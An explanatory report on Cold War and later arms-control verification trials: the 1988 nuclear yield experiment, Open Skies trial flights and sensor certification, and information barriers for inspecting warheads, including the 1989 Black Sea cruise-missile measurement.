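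The contact between weapons laboratories lasted much longer than nuclear testing did. In 2018, veterans of the experiment from the Russian laboratory in Snezhinsk wrote to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, that the experiment had started exchanges involving thousands of scientists on both sides. In his reply, Hecker mentioned more than 20 years of joint work. Both governments sent delegations to Nevada for the 25th anniversary in 2013, but neither marked the 30th in 2018, when relations were much worse.

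### The Reagan administration's case

The Reagan administration openly opposed an early test ban. In its published policy, which the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted, it called a complete ban a long-term objective. It said some testing would be necessary as long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. A ban would have to wait for deep arms reductions, much better verification, more confidence-building measures and a better balance of conventional forces.

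On this view, the first step was to repair the 150-kiloton treaty. Defense Department witnesses told Congress in 1987 that cheating had become more valuable since 1974. They said Soviet missiles now carried smaller warheads, mostly of around 500 kilotons, so Soviet designers could learn much of what they needed from an illegal test of 300 to 450 kilotons. If seismology might miss such a test, a more accurate method was justified. The White House accordingly presented the experiment as a success for a "practical and measured approach" in its statement on the Semipalatinsk explosion, which is in the Reagan Library.

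This argument has some merit, because a government that doubts its rival's compliance with a modest limit has reason to hesitate over a stricter one, and the uncertainty at the uncalibrated Soviet site was real. But the military point was weaker than it sounded, because both countries had been free to run large tests until the limit took effect in 1976. The director of Lawrence Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, said in 1987 that the United States had used that time to certify its new strategic warheads. The laboratory assumed that the Soviets had done the same.

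The same White House statement called the experiment a US initiative. Reagan had invited Soviet specialists to see CORRTEX in Nevada in April 1986, but the Soviet side made the 1987 proposal to hold tests in both countries using both methods.

### The argument that the dispute served delay

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute over accuracy was largely spurious. They say officials who opposed a complete test ban exaggerated the weakness of seismology and then offered CORRTEX as the remedy, knowing that it could not detect a secret test.

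Their technical argument rests mainly on the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 finding that seismology at a calibrated site would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. In the same study, the office noted that the official standard had changed from an uncertainty factor of two to 1.3, and that many people suspected the government of choosing the new figure because CORRTEX was supposed to achieve it.

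This support is less independent than it seems, because van der Vink directed the 1988 study. When the article appeared in 1993, he worked for IRIS, a university consortium that ran seismic stations, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which campaigned for a test ban. But other specialists reached similar conclusions. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed the accusations of Soviet cheating on a failure to allow for the geology of the two sites. They worked for two government-funded institutions, Evernden for the US Geological Survey and Marsh for Argonne National Laboratory.

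The accusations continued after the evidence for them had weakened. On 26 February 1987 Milo Nordyke, who led treaty verification research at Livermore, told the Senate that statistical studies showed Soviet testing was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. Twelve days later a presidential report to Congress again called a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation". In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, treated uncertainty about compliance as evidence of cheating. He told a House committee that the United States called violations likely because it aimed to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and could not yet do so.

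The charge softened after the experiment. In February 1990 the Bush administration reported only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The calibration data exchanged in 1988 and the new president's wish to ratify the treaty may each have contributed. If the data changed officials' minds, the experiment resolved a doubt that at least some of them sincerely held.

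The evidence of deliberate delay comes from officials themselves. Frank Gaffney, until recently a senior Pentagon official for nuclear arms control, wrote in *Defense News* on 5 September 1988, between the two explosions, that colleagues who wanted to slow the movement towards a test ban saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. In their view, the more time negotiators spent on methods that were useless for a complete ban, the easier it would be to resist one. Gaffney also opposed a ban, so he had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing motive for others who did. The following month, *Scientific American* reported that White House officials had privately made a similar argument, that apparent progress would draw attention away from supporters of a real ban.

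These remarks show what some officials hoped for, but not that it worked. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* notes that Reagan broke off the talks on a complete ban in 1982. That was six years before the explosions, so the experiment could only have helped to keep those talks from resuming.

One episode shows how work on verification could delay a wider test ban. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for American tests above one kiloton during 1987, provided that the Soviets also refrained and accepted monitoring. The House dropped the measure that autumn, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, after the administration agreed to submit the 1974 and 1976 treaties to the Senate. Congress had given up an immediate halt to most testing in return for progress on the old treaties, which then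 needed new verification rules. When Bush finally submitted those rules in 1990, the administration said it would need an unspecified period of experience with them before considering further limits.

### The private seismic stations

The NRDC's agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, signed on 28 May 1986, provided for three seismic stations in Kazakhstan and three near the main American test site. A team from three American universities set up the first Kazakh station on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million. Instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep at the permanent stations would be able to detect explosions of a few tons at the test site.

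The project was private on the American side, but the Soviet leadership passed a resolution supporting it on the day the first station began work. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) also ordered publicity, including a television report from a station and a newspaper interview with Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet side. Gorbachev had halted Soviet testing in August 1985 and was urging Reagan to do the same. The presence of American scientists at a Soviet test site made his proposal look more serious.

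Washington did not give Soviet seismologists the same access. They could visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test range only if they also watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX. They declined, and the scientists had to choose the American sites without the visit. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, a Russian history of the project, point out that the American instruments in Kazakhstan were already running by then.

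The stations at first had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record because the Soviet halt lasted until February 1987, so the scientists used chemical explosives instead. In September 1987 Americans and Soviets together set off three large charges near Semipalatinsk. The Office of Technology Assessment published a recording, made 255 kilometres away, in which a ten-ton explosion is clearly visible even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time. For the American half of the work, the team detonated ten tons of TNT under Nevada's Black Rock Desert on 29 April 1988, according to the Black Rock Desert Wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment*. These blasts helped calibrate the seismic readings, but ten tons is one fifteen-thousandth of 150 kilotons, so the scientists learned more about detecting small explosions than about measuring large ones.

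Detection was the harder problem for a complete ban. A state could muffle a small nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which might weaken the low-frequency signal by a factor of 70. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, together with rules on large industrial blasts, could catch such tests down to a few kilotons. It found no convincing evidence that existing methods could reliably tell tests below one or two kilotons from earthquakes and mining. The administration's doubts about verifying a complete ban therefore had some basis, but they concerned very small explosions, and CORRTEX did nothing to resolve them.

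More seismic stations would have helped. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 in the Soviet Union. The Soviets seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan while criticising seismologists for having no data from Soviet territory. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that comparing readings from such stations with CORRTEX would serve "no practical purpose". In the same testimony it complained that the accuracy claimed for seismology lacked supporting data.

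Scientists built a network anyway, through a Joint Seismic Program that IRIS and the Geological Survey set up with the Soviet Academy in April 1988. By 1993 the network had 11 stations working in the former Soviet Union and seven under construction, and a similar number in the United States were sending data to Russia. It owed more to the private project than to the governments' experiment, and it was much closer to what a complete ban would need.

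### Who judged whether a ban was verifiable

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that a conflict of interest made delay possible. The institutions that advised the US government on whether it could verify a test ban also opposed one. The Energy Department ran the test site and the weapons laboratories, and the Defense Department was the customer for the weapons. Both departments also paid for much of the research on monitoring. Amramina and Pilipenko add that because professional seismologists disagreed, the administration could always find an expert opinion that suited it.

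In the Soviet Union too, according to Amramina and Pilipenko, the Defence Ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons had opposed monitoring agreements with the United States, although their ministers signed the memorandum on which the 1986 resolution rested. Soviet censors removed articles about the alleged violations from foreign journals before they reached libraries, even articles arguing that there had been none. Van der Vink and Paine suspect that Soviet weapons scientists, like their American counterparts, welcomed CORRTEX because it relieved pressure for a complete ban.

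Nordyke's testimony shows that not everyone in these institutions protected their employer's position. The critics were not neutral either. Amramina and Pilipenko say the private project got the stalled negotiations moving, but both are affiliated with the institute that ran the project's Soviet half. In a report promoting its own work, the NRDC claimed that its stations led to the House vote of August 1986.

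### What would have happened without it

Without the experiment, the 150-kiloton treaty would probably still have entered into force, perhaps somewhat later. Both countries already said they were observing the limit, and talks on new rules were under way before the explosions. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that after the failed moratorium, Moscow's main concern in the testing talks had been "not to offend" Washington, because it wanted agreements on strategic nuclear weapons and conventional forces. The Soviet government might well have accepted CORRTEX without a trial for that reason. The first measurements under the treaty would then have served as the trial, with more at stake if something went wrong.

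A complete ban before 1992 seems unlikely in either case. Reagan and Bush both opposed one, and even in July 1992 Bush offered only to limit American testing to six explosions a year. Congress went further that September, stopping tests until July 1993 and requiring them to end in 1996 unless another country was still testing. The future of testing was one of the first issues President Clinton faced when he took office in January 1993, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019).

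By then the Soviet programme had stopped for reasons that had little to do with measuring yields. In February 1989 two underground tests leaked radioactive material in Kazakhstan. Five thousand people came to a protest meeting in Alma-Ata, the republic's capital, at two days' notice, and a leader of the protest movement won a seat in the Soviet parliament. The last explosion at the test site took place in October 1989, and the site closed permanently in August 1991. Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, Russia kept to it, and France joined in April 1992.

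If the experiment delayed a ban, it most likely did so through Congress, where the House had voted in 1986 and again in May 1987 to stop most testing. The continuing talks gave the White House a reason to ask for patience. Without them, Congress might have acted before 1992, but the Senate would have had to agree, and supporters would probably have needed enough votes in both chambers to override a veto.

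## What did the Open Skies trial flights test?

States used the Open Skies trial flights to work out how to let a rival's aircraft fly over their military sites and how to make sure that its cameras were no sharper than agreed. Hardly anyone doubted that aerial photography worked, because air forces had been photographing each other's bases for decades. The 1988 nuclear experiment, by contrast, compared two ways of measuring the same explosion.

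President Eisenhower proposed mutual observation flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected the idea. President Bush revived it in May 1989 and extended it to all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The resulting treaty of March 1992 opens each member's whole territory to such flights, up to a yearly quota. The host country inspects the aircraft beforehand and sends escorts on the flight, and any member can buy copies of the pictures. Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004) explain in *Open Skies* that the limits on resolution allow analysts to identify major weapon systems but not to study them in detail. The flights also had a symbolic purpose. NATO (1989) called a country's willingness to be overflown "a highly significant political act" in itself.

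### The first flight, over Hungary

Canada was due to host the first Open Skies conference in February 1990 and arranged a trial flight with Hungary to prepare. On 6 January a Canadian C-130 transport plane took off from Budapest and flew a large figure of eight over Hungarian and Soviet military sites. It flew for three hours at heights between 1,500 and 4,900 metres. The crew had no cameras or imaging radar and looked out of the windows instead, according to a Canadian diplomat quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Open Skies' Inspection Takes Off*. The newspaper reported that the flight was judged a complete success because it proved that two countries from opposing alliances could set up an inspection flight quickly and safely.

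The conferences in Ottawa and Budapest that spring stalled over matters the flight had left out. Western states wanted cameras with a resolution of 15 centimetres and radar with a resolution of 3 metres. The Soviet Union would accept nothing finer than 30 centimetres and 10 metres (Office of Technology Assessment, *Verification Technologies*, 1991). Viktor Karpov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, also warned that a foreign aircraft could carry a hidden sensor too small for inspectors to find easily. Moscow therefore wanted a shared pool of aircraft, or the right to insist on using its own. It also wanted every participant to have access to all the images. The Americans objected that sharing them would encourage countries to improve their camouflage (Clear and Block, *The Treaty on Open Skies*, 1999). The Budapest conference ended in May 1990 without a treaty, and the talks did not resume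 until September 1991.

### Hungary and Romania go ahead on their own

Romania did not want to wait for the stalled treaty, and soon after the Budapest conference it offered Hungary a bilateral agreement. Hungary accepted in January 1991. The two delegations wrote the main text in three days in February and all eight annexes in two and a half days in March. They signed on 11 May and sent the text to the United Nations for circulation ten days later. They worked this fast partly because they started from the stalled treaty's draft.

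Hungary and Romania had long-standing disputes about the Hungarian minority in Romania, which Warsaw Pact membership had kept Hungary from raising fully. But they had little to fear from each other's technology, because both used closely related Soviet-built aircraft and had only aerial cameras and video. Their agreement gave each country four flights a year at 24 hours' notice. It set no limit on image resolution, so they did not need a method for checking compliance with one.

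On 29 June a Romanian An-30 made a demonstration flight over both countries, while observers from the other negotiating states followed in a second aircraft. Hungarian inspectors had searched the An-30 for hidden sensors in less than three hours. They knew where to look because their air force had flown the type for decades. A French double camera recorded each scene on two rolls of film, one for each side, so they could share the data without copying film.

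The weather made the flight more informative than a clear day would have. Over Hungary the crew flew at 1,500 metres and got a resolution of 10 to 15 centimetres. Over Romania, where the cloud came down to 400 metres in places, they flew at 200 to 250 metres and got 2 to 3 centimetres. Navigation was the worst problem. The aircraft had obsolete equipment and no detailed maps of the sites, and the crew sometimes needed three or four passes to get a good picture, although the agreement prohibited repeated passes in a real inspection.

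By the end of 1998, the two countries had flown more than 30 observation flights under the agreement, while Russia had still not ratified the larger treaty. Each flight cost Hungary only about 5,000 euros, mostly for fuel, because the air force combined it with required training. About 80 to 85 per cent of the images were of good quality. Dunay and colleagues credit the flights with helping to improve relations between the countries. One of them, Márton Krasznai, was a Hungarian diplomat closely involved in Open Skies, so this is partly a participant's view. Both countries also wanted to join Western institutions, which gave them another reason to improve relations.

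### The flight over Canada

Political events revived the larger negotiations. The Soviet Union had moved more than 57,000 heavy weapons out of the area covered by the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Most were beyond the reach of the treaty's inspectors, but Open Skies flights could cover their new locations. After the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, Soviet negotiators became much more flexible. By the end of the year the parties had drafted about a third of the text, but they still disagreed on sensors and on sharing data.

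Canada then invited Hungary to make the return flight and equipped the aircraft to help with these disagreements. On 15 January 1992 fourteen observers from the two countries flew the route in a transport plane to learn to recognise the targets and test the procedure for crossing restricted airspace. The route included an air base, an army base, two nuclear power stations and a car factory. The next day a Convair 580 flew the route with a mapping camera, imaging radar, a low-light television camera and an ordinary video camera. Two companies processed the film and radar data in less than 24 hours.

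Winkler, Krasznai and Banner compare the photographs and radar images in *Aerial Photography, Photogrammetry and Microwave Remote sensing Instruments in the Verification Activities*. The photographs had a resolution of 15 centimetres, which let analysts make out the windscreens of cars parked at the factory and the sleepers under nearby railway tracks, and identify the types of aircraft at an airfield. On the radar images, which had a resolution of 6 metres, the same aircraft were dots, perhaps a single pixel each. Radar works at night and through cloud, and it sometimes drew attention to an object that blended into its surroundings in the photograph. Otherwise it added little, and Winkler and colleagues concluded that 6 metres was too coarse for the treaty's purposes.

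The trial flights also yielded practical lessons. Copying the data took long enough that the treaty's timetable had to allow for it. A single large-format camera could replace the double camera if technicians made a good contact copy of the film. Countries without modern navigation systems would be at a disadvantage. Because costs were high, states should lease equipment and fly together.

The organisers meant to present the results to the negotiators in Vienna, who were holding their last conference that same week. It is hard to find much influence on the resolution limits, though:

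| Sensor | Soviet position, 1990 | Western position, 1990 | Flight of January 1992 | Treaty limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 30 cm | 15 cm | 15 cm | 30 cm |
| Radar | 10 m | 3 m | 6 m | 3 m |

The treaty's camera limit matches the Soviet opening position and its radar limit matches the Western one, which looks like a bargain. The poor radar images may have strengthened the case for the 3-metre radar limit, but most NATO states had wanted that figure since 1990. The practical lessons fit the final treaty better, since it allows states to form groups and use each other's aircraft, although the negotiators had been discussing such arrangements before the flight.

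### Checking how sharp a camera is

The negotiators signed the treaty without agreeing on how to verify the resolution limits. They left that question to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, a body in Vienna that includes every treaty member and decides by consensus. It first met on 2 April 1992, nine days after the signing, and by 2000 it had adopted 24 binding decisions.

The commission's decision on cameras, in June 1992, surprised many observers. It defined resolution as the width of the narrowest black bar that an analyst can distinguish from its neighbour in a pattern of black and white bars. Photographic specialists usually count the bar together with the white gap beside it, so the treaty's 30 centimetres would be 60 by their standard. Participants who had expected sharper pictures were disappointed, though 30 centimetres by the new definition is enough to detect ordinary military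 vehicles.

To test a camera, the crew photographs a pattern of this kind on the ground. The German target, spray-painted on folding aluminium sheets, has 19 pairs of black bars. The widest bars measure 50 centimetres, and each pair is about 11 per cent narrower than the one before, down to 6.25 centimetres. Ten inspectors from different countries examine the negatives through a magnifier, and each picks the narrowest pair whose bars he or she can still tell apart. The organisers discard the highest and lowest results and average the other eight.

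A sharp camera is still legal if it flies high enough, so the test produces a minimum height for each combination of camera, lens, film and filter:

Hmin = (1/n) Σ Hᵢ × (30/Lᵢ) × (0.4/Kᵢ)^0.45

Here n is the number of photographs, at least five. For each photograph, Hᵢ is the aircraft's height in metres, Lᵢ is the measured resolution in centimetres, and Kᵢ is the contrast between a black and a white panel on the target. Analysts calculate K as (C − 1)/(C + 1), where C is the ratio of the two panels' exposures on the film.

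Suppose a camera can separate 25-centimetre bars from 1,500 metres at the standard contrast of 0.4. It reaches the 30-centimetre limit at 1,500 × 30/25, or 1,800 metres, and may not take pictures below that height. The formula's last factor corrects for haze, which makes the bars harder to separate, so the camera seems less sharp than it is. If the contrast is only 0.3, the minimum height rises to about 2,050 metres. The formula has worked well in clear weather, but some specialists doubted that it allowed enough for the atmosphere. In practice the parties tolerated resolutions between 25 and 35 centimetres.

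Early test flights showed that low cloud could ruin a flight under this rule, because aircraft with the cameras then in use could not go much below 800 to 1,000 metres without breaking the limit. The Romanian crew of 1991 had avoided this problem by flying at 200 metres, which they could do because their agreement set no such limit. Crews under the treaty sometimes used filters that deliberately degraded the image so that they could fly lower.

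Radar needed its own procedure. In October and November 1992, Canadian, Danish and Russian aircraft flew three very different radars over specially designed targets in Hungary. The commission used the results to write more detailed rules, but the flights also raised doubts about whether radar images with 3-metre resolution were worth their high cost.

### Ten years of test flights

A C-130 from the Benelux countries made the first test flight after the signing, flying over Poland on the day the commission first met. By the end of 2001 the signatories had carried out about 350 flights among themselves and another 42 involving other states. Every signatory except Iceland and Kyrgyzstan took part, and Germany was involved in 38 per cent of the flights. At first the crews mainly tested procedures, but the flights gradually became routine. The 64 flights in 1999 equalled 39 per cent of the treaty's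 initial yearly quotas, and Dunay and colleagues describe the later years as "quasi-implementation".

Some flights produced information that states wanted for its own sake. German crews photographed sites beyond the Urals where Russia was getting rid of weapons under the conventional-forces treaty. Russia also allowed flights over silos for intercontinental missiles. In June 1999, as American forces gathered for Kosovo, a Russian crew flew over US bases in Germany. The host countries allowed these flights over sensitive sites, even in tense times, though they had no legal duty to do so.

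Three demonstration flights over Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1997 were a harder test. The former warring parties and the NATO-led peacekeeping force that controlled the airspace all had to give permission. A few days before the first flight, an anti-aircraft battery locked on to a NATO aircraft, so the controllers made the Hungarian and Romanian crew fly at 5,000 to 6,000 metres, and the pictures were poor. Still, representatives of all the parties helped to prepare the flight and afterwards supported the idea of a regional agreement. The demonstrations had made the idea acceptable, but none of the parties owned a suitable aeroplane, so in 2000 they settled for helicopters with video cameras, which each party would provide for flights within its own boundaries.

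The test flights departed from the treaty's rules in two ways. Only the states involved in a flight shared its images, whereas under the treaty any member could request them. The partners also excluded some airspace, although the treaty does not let a host close an area for national security reasons. The trials therefore gave little practice in handling cases where an inspector insisted on access to a place the host wanted to keep off limits.

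### Rehearsing certification

*Sensor certification* is the parties' joint check that an aircraft's sensors stay within the agreed limits. In June 1997 Germany held what was probably the first comprehensive rehearsal to follow the treaty's rules strictly. So many states were interested that the organisers had to limit attendance to 40 observers, the treaty's maximum, from 20 countries. The observers inspected the aircraft near Cologne, measured the target's contrast at an airfield 80 kilometres away and watched technicians develop the film overnight. All 24 combinations of sensor, film, filter and height passed. Three months later the aircraft crashed off Namibia, and Germany did not replace it.

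A larger rehearsal took place near Munich in the summer of 2001, with aircraft from Canada, Hungary, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. All of their sensors met expectations, but a German and a French target gave minimum heights that differed by 20 per cent because their bars were spaced differently. By the formula, that equals 6 centimetres of resolution at the 30-centimetre limit, slightly more than the 5 centimetres the parties tolerated, so a camera could pass on one target and fail on the other. Dunay and colleagues recommend a single design, but the commission's arrangements for 2002 let states choose which target to use.

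The trials also exposed weaknesses in equipment. Ten countries shared one container of cameras, which they mounted under the wing of a C-130. The crew could not replace film or fix a failed camera in flight. Between missions the container went back into storage in Brussels, which gave the countries less freedom to schedule flights. They still kept it, and it passed certification in June 2002.

The commission had agreed that a state could submit minimum heights it had already measured, and the other parties would only have to confirm them. The parties practised this in 2001, which made the real certifications in 2002 considerably easier. Aircraft and sensors used by 16 states had passed certification by July 2002, and the first flights under the treaty's quotas began that August, seven months after the treaty entered into force.

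### Why the treaty still took ten years

Most signatories ratified the treaty quickly. Twenty-two had deposited their ratifications by mid-1995, but the treaty could not enter into force without Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. The Ukrainian parliament failed to approve it in 1996 and 1998, partly because of the cost of preparing airfields, and ratified it in March 2000. President Yeltsin sent it to the Russian parliament in September 1994, but he and the parliament were deadlocked on many other issues, and many in the Russian military remembered American spy flights. The United States cared more about getting Russia to ratify a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. The Russian parliament approved Open Skies in April 2001, after Yeltsin had left office, and Belarus followed.

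The test flights may have made Russia slightly more likely to ratify the treaty. Russia took part more often from the mid-1990s and became more cooperative in the commission. According to a 2001 analysis for the Russian parliament, the treaty would add 6 to 7 per cent to the information the country collected, and Russia could earn money by leasing out its aircraft. Years of test flights would have made such estimates easier to believe. But the flights could equally have reduced the pressure to ratify, because Russia could already photograph other countries by mutual agreement while keeping the right to refuse flights.

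The delay also slowed the technical work. The commission's working groups had settled many questions, but not all, when they stopped meeting after 1997, and they resumed only when Russian ratification was certain. Few signatories developed the more expensive sensors, and in 2004 Russia and the United States were still developing their radar and infrared equipment for Open Skies. The trials had prepared crews, procedures and film cameras very thoroughly, but most of that preparation could not be used under the treaty until parliaments ratified it.

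### Digital cameras and the withdrawals

Members had made 1,500 observation flights by October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). By then their main technical dispute was over digital cameras. During the original negotiations, Russia was behind in digital imaging and refused to allow electro-optical sensors as a general category, so the treaty permitted only video cameras from that category but let the commission add other sensors later by consensus. By the 2010s, Russia was fitting its aircraft with digital cameras while the Americans still used film.

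In 2016 American defence officials warned Congress that digital images would help Russian intelligence. In September 2018 the United States refused to certify a Russian Tu-214 with digital cameras, but signed the certification later that month. Certification could establish that the cameras' resolution was no finer than the treaty limit of 30 centimetres, but not how much more Russian analysts might learn from digital images than from film, which was closer to the American concern.

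Aviation Week's *Do Not Give Up Open Skies Leadership* reports that President Trump decided on 21 May 2020 to leave the treaty, a move that the former CIA director Michael Hayden called "insane". The American withdrawal took effect that November. Washington's main complaints were that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and along part of its border with Georgia. The test flights had avoided such disputes by leaving out contested airspace.

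Russia, which had argued in 1990 for sharing all images, now asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their images to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted, and it left the treaty in December 2021.

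## How have states tested inspections of objects they must keep secret?

Open Skies protected military secrets by limiting how sharp a photograph could be. Nuclear warheads need a different approach, because the measurements that distinguish a real warhead from a fake can also reveal its design. Several governments have tested instruments that take detailed measurements of a warhead but show the inspector only a pass or a fail. Governments have worked on these instruments for decades, but no arms control treaty has yet relied on one.

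According to Baker, past agreements mainly tracked nuclear materials and delivery vehicles such as missiles, which inspectors can check with simple measurements. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would be harder to verify because warheads are smaller and more secret. The secrecy is also a legal duty. Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the recognised nuclear powers from helping other states to acquire nuclear weapons, so they could not show a warhead design to inspectors from those states or from the IAEA.

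### What close inspection reveals

In 1967 the US government ran an exercise called Field Test 34 to find out how much Soviet inspectors would learn if they monitored the dismantling of American warheads. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010), in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, describe the results. American military officers played the inspectors. They examined 72 objects, 40 real weapons and 32 fakes, and had to say which were which. The organisers varied how closely they could look:

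| What the inspectors could use | Secrets exposed by examining the objects | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Exterior, weight and dimensions | 2 | 48% |
| Also a look through open access doors, and a Geiger counter | 4 | 68% |
| Also photographs, and neutron and gamma-ray detectors | 6 | 75% |
| Also X-ray images | 58 | 80% |

With the least access, the inspectors did no better than chance. X-rays exposed 52 more secrets but raised the share of correct verdicts by only five percentage points. That gain is doubtful, because four-man teams were right more often without X-rays (89 per cent) than with them (78 per cent).

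The lowest level of access exposed 34 secrets and the highest exposed 112, counting every stage from the first tour of the plants to the chemical analysis of the recovered material. The organisers had not tried to hide them. They concluded that a purpose-built plant with tight restrictions could protect almost all classified information, but that inspectors working under those restrictions would have "very low" confidence in what they saw.

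The exercise also showed how easily a host can rig a laboratory. The inspectors had to check the recovered uranium and plutonium with the host's equipment, which the organisers had secretly altered. One instrument was adjusted by remote control to overstate the proportion of uranium-235 by two per cent. The inspectors detected seven of 187 deceptions, mostly because equipment malfunctioned or laboratory staff made mistakes. Three professional scientists who did all the work themselves missed all 12 deceptions tried on them. The organisers recommended that inspectors have complete control of the equipment, preferably in their own laboratories. But no host would let a rival take secret material home or bring an unexamined instrument near a warhead.

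### How an information barrier works

Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector can identify them through a container wall. The full set of readings can also reveal the exact mix of isotopes and sometimes the mass and arrangement of the material. British scientists who measured British warheads found that a rival might be able to deduce the design from the raw readings.

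An *information barrier* stands between the detector and the inspector. It works in five steps:

1. The parties agree on a few attributes that the object should have, and on a threshold for each that is not itself secret.
2. A detector measures the radiation coming from a sealed container.
3. A computer in a closed box compares the readings with the thresholds.
4. The box shows a green light if the object passes and a red light if it fails.
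5. The computer deletes the readings.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out one set of attributes in the late 1990s. The object had to contain plutonium, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and the plutonium's mass had to exceed an agreed minimum. If the true ratio is 15 to 1, the inspector sees a green light and learns that the ratio is at least 10 to 1, but not its exact value.

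A lump of weapons-grade plutonium would also pass this test, so a green light does not prove that the container holds a warhead. In a more demanding test, the instrument stores the radiation pattern of one warhead as a *template* and checks whether other objects match it. This works only if the first warhead was genuine, and a host could present a fake. Specialists call this the *initialisation problem*. One proposed solution is to take the template from a weapon already mounted on a missile, since a state is unlikely to deploy fakes. The template is itself secret, so the proposal also included encrypting it with two keys so that neither side could read or change it alone.

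Some physicists have tried to avoid recording secret information at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes two such methods. In 2014 Alexander Glaser and colleagues proposed firing neutrons at an object and, in effect, measuring only differences. Their calculations suggested that this could detect missing material without revealing anything about the design. In 2016 Scott Kemp and colleagues proposed scrambling the measurement physically, so the inspector would not have to trust any electronics or software.

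### Who handles the instrument last

The inspector has to authenticate the instrument, in case the host has built it to always report a pass, and the host has to certify it, in case the inspector has built it to secretly store the readings. Each side wants to be the last to handle it, since whoever has it last can alter it. To solve this, *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes that the two sides design the instrument together and build several identical copies, all of which the host certifies. The inspector then picks one copy at random for the inspection and another to take home and dismantle. The second copy never goes near a warhead, so the inspector can examine it freely without endangering the host's secrets. The two sides jointly seal the spare copies and test the chosen instrument before using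 it.

A simple calculation shows how much protection the random choice gives. Suppose there are ten copies, the host has tampered with k of them, and the inspector will always notice tampering in the copy that he or she dismantles. The host succeeds only if the inspector uses an altered copy and dismantles a clean one:

P(success) = (k/10) × ((10 − k)/9)

The host does best by altering five copies, which gives it a 28 per cent chance of success and a 50 per cent chance of being caught. If the inspector dismantles three copies instead of one, the host's best chance of success falls to about 13 per cent. The method deters tampering but does not rule it out, and it does not protect against a flaw in the shared design, which every copy would have. Both sides must also keep track of every copy throughout, and MacArthur and colleagues warn that the process can be cumbersome and expensive.

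Simple hardware is easier to examine. Britain and Norway built their own information barrier from standard commercial components in removable modules. Before the barrier was used, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module and could then take the original away to check. The designers also wrote the software in two languages, one close to ordinary text and one close to machine code, to find out which was easier to authenticate.

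Seals protect an instrument or container while one side is absent. In the British–Norwegian trials, the inspectors mixed glitter into glue, spread it on each seal and photographed the random pattern. Later they photographed it again and switched rapidly between the two pictures, so that any change would stand out.

Researchers are still working on authentication. Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists papers from December 2025 and January 2026 on detecting tampering with radiation sensors. The same conflict would arise in a data centre, and Baker recommends developing ways to inspect AI chips without exposing their users' data.

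### A Soviet warhead in the Black Sea

On 5 July 1989 the Soviet government let American scientists measure the nuclear warhead of a cruise missile aboard the *Slava*, a cruiser anchored off Yalta. The Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating the START treaty and disagreed about nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines. The Soviet Union wanted to limit these missiles and said that limits could be verified, but the United States, which was ahead in deploying them, said they could not. The US Navy also opposed any Soviet inspection of its ships and had a policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons.

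*The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) describes the experiment as an attempt to break this impasse. The American team came from the NRDC, the environmental group behind the seismic stations in Kazakhstan. Its leader, Thomas Cochran, said the US government discouraged the trip because the Soviets might then ask for a return visit.

The Americans placed a germanium detector on the missile's launcher, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. Within 10 or 20 minutes (accounts differ) they had clear signals from uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Because they used no information barrier, they also learned that the uranium was highly enriched, that some of it had been in a reactor, and that almost no heavy metal lay between it and the detector. The team concluded that none of this was sensitive design information, and most other analysts agree. Cochran suggested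 that readings from several distances could have revealed more, such as the spacing of the weapon's two stages, so the team took only one reading.

In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) estimated that the same equipment could probably have identified the isotopes from four metres away. A Soviet helicopter with a much larger detector picked up neutrons from the warhead at up to 76 metres, but its crew could not tell what type of warhead it was. Another Soviet team tried to detect the warhead from a passing ship and failed.

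The conditions were easy because the launcher was above deck and had no shielding, and the Soviets had shown the Americans where the warhead was. The trial showed that visitors could recognise a warhead that the host wanted them to find, but it did much less to answer the American objection that a state could hide such small missiles. START left them out, and in 1990 the two governments settled for a limit of 880 on longer-range nuclear missiles of this kind, with annual declarations. They promised to look for acceptable ways to verify limits but held no further trials.

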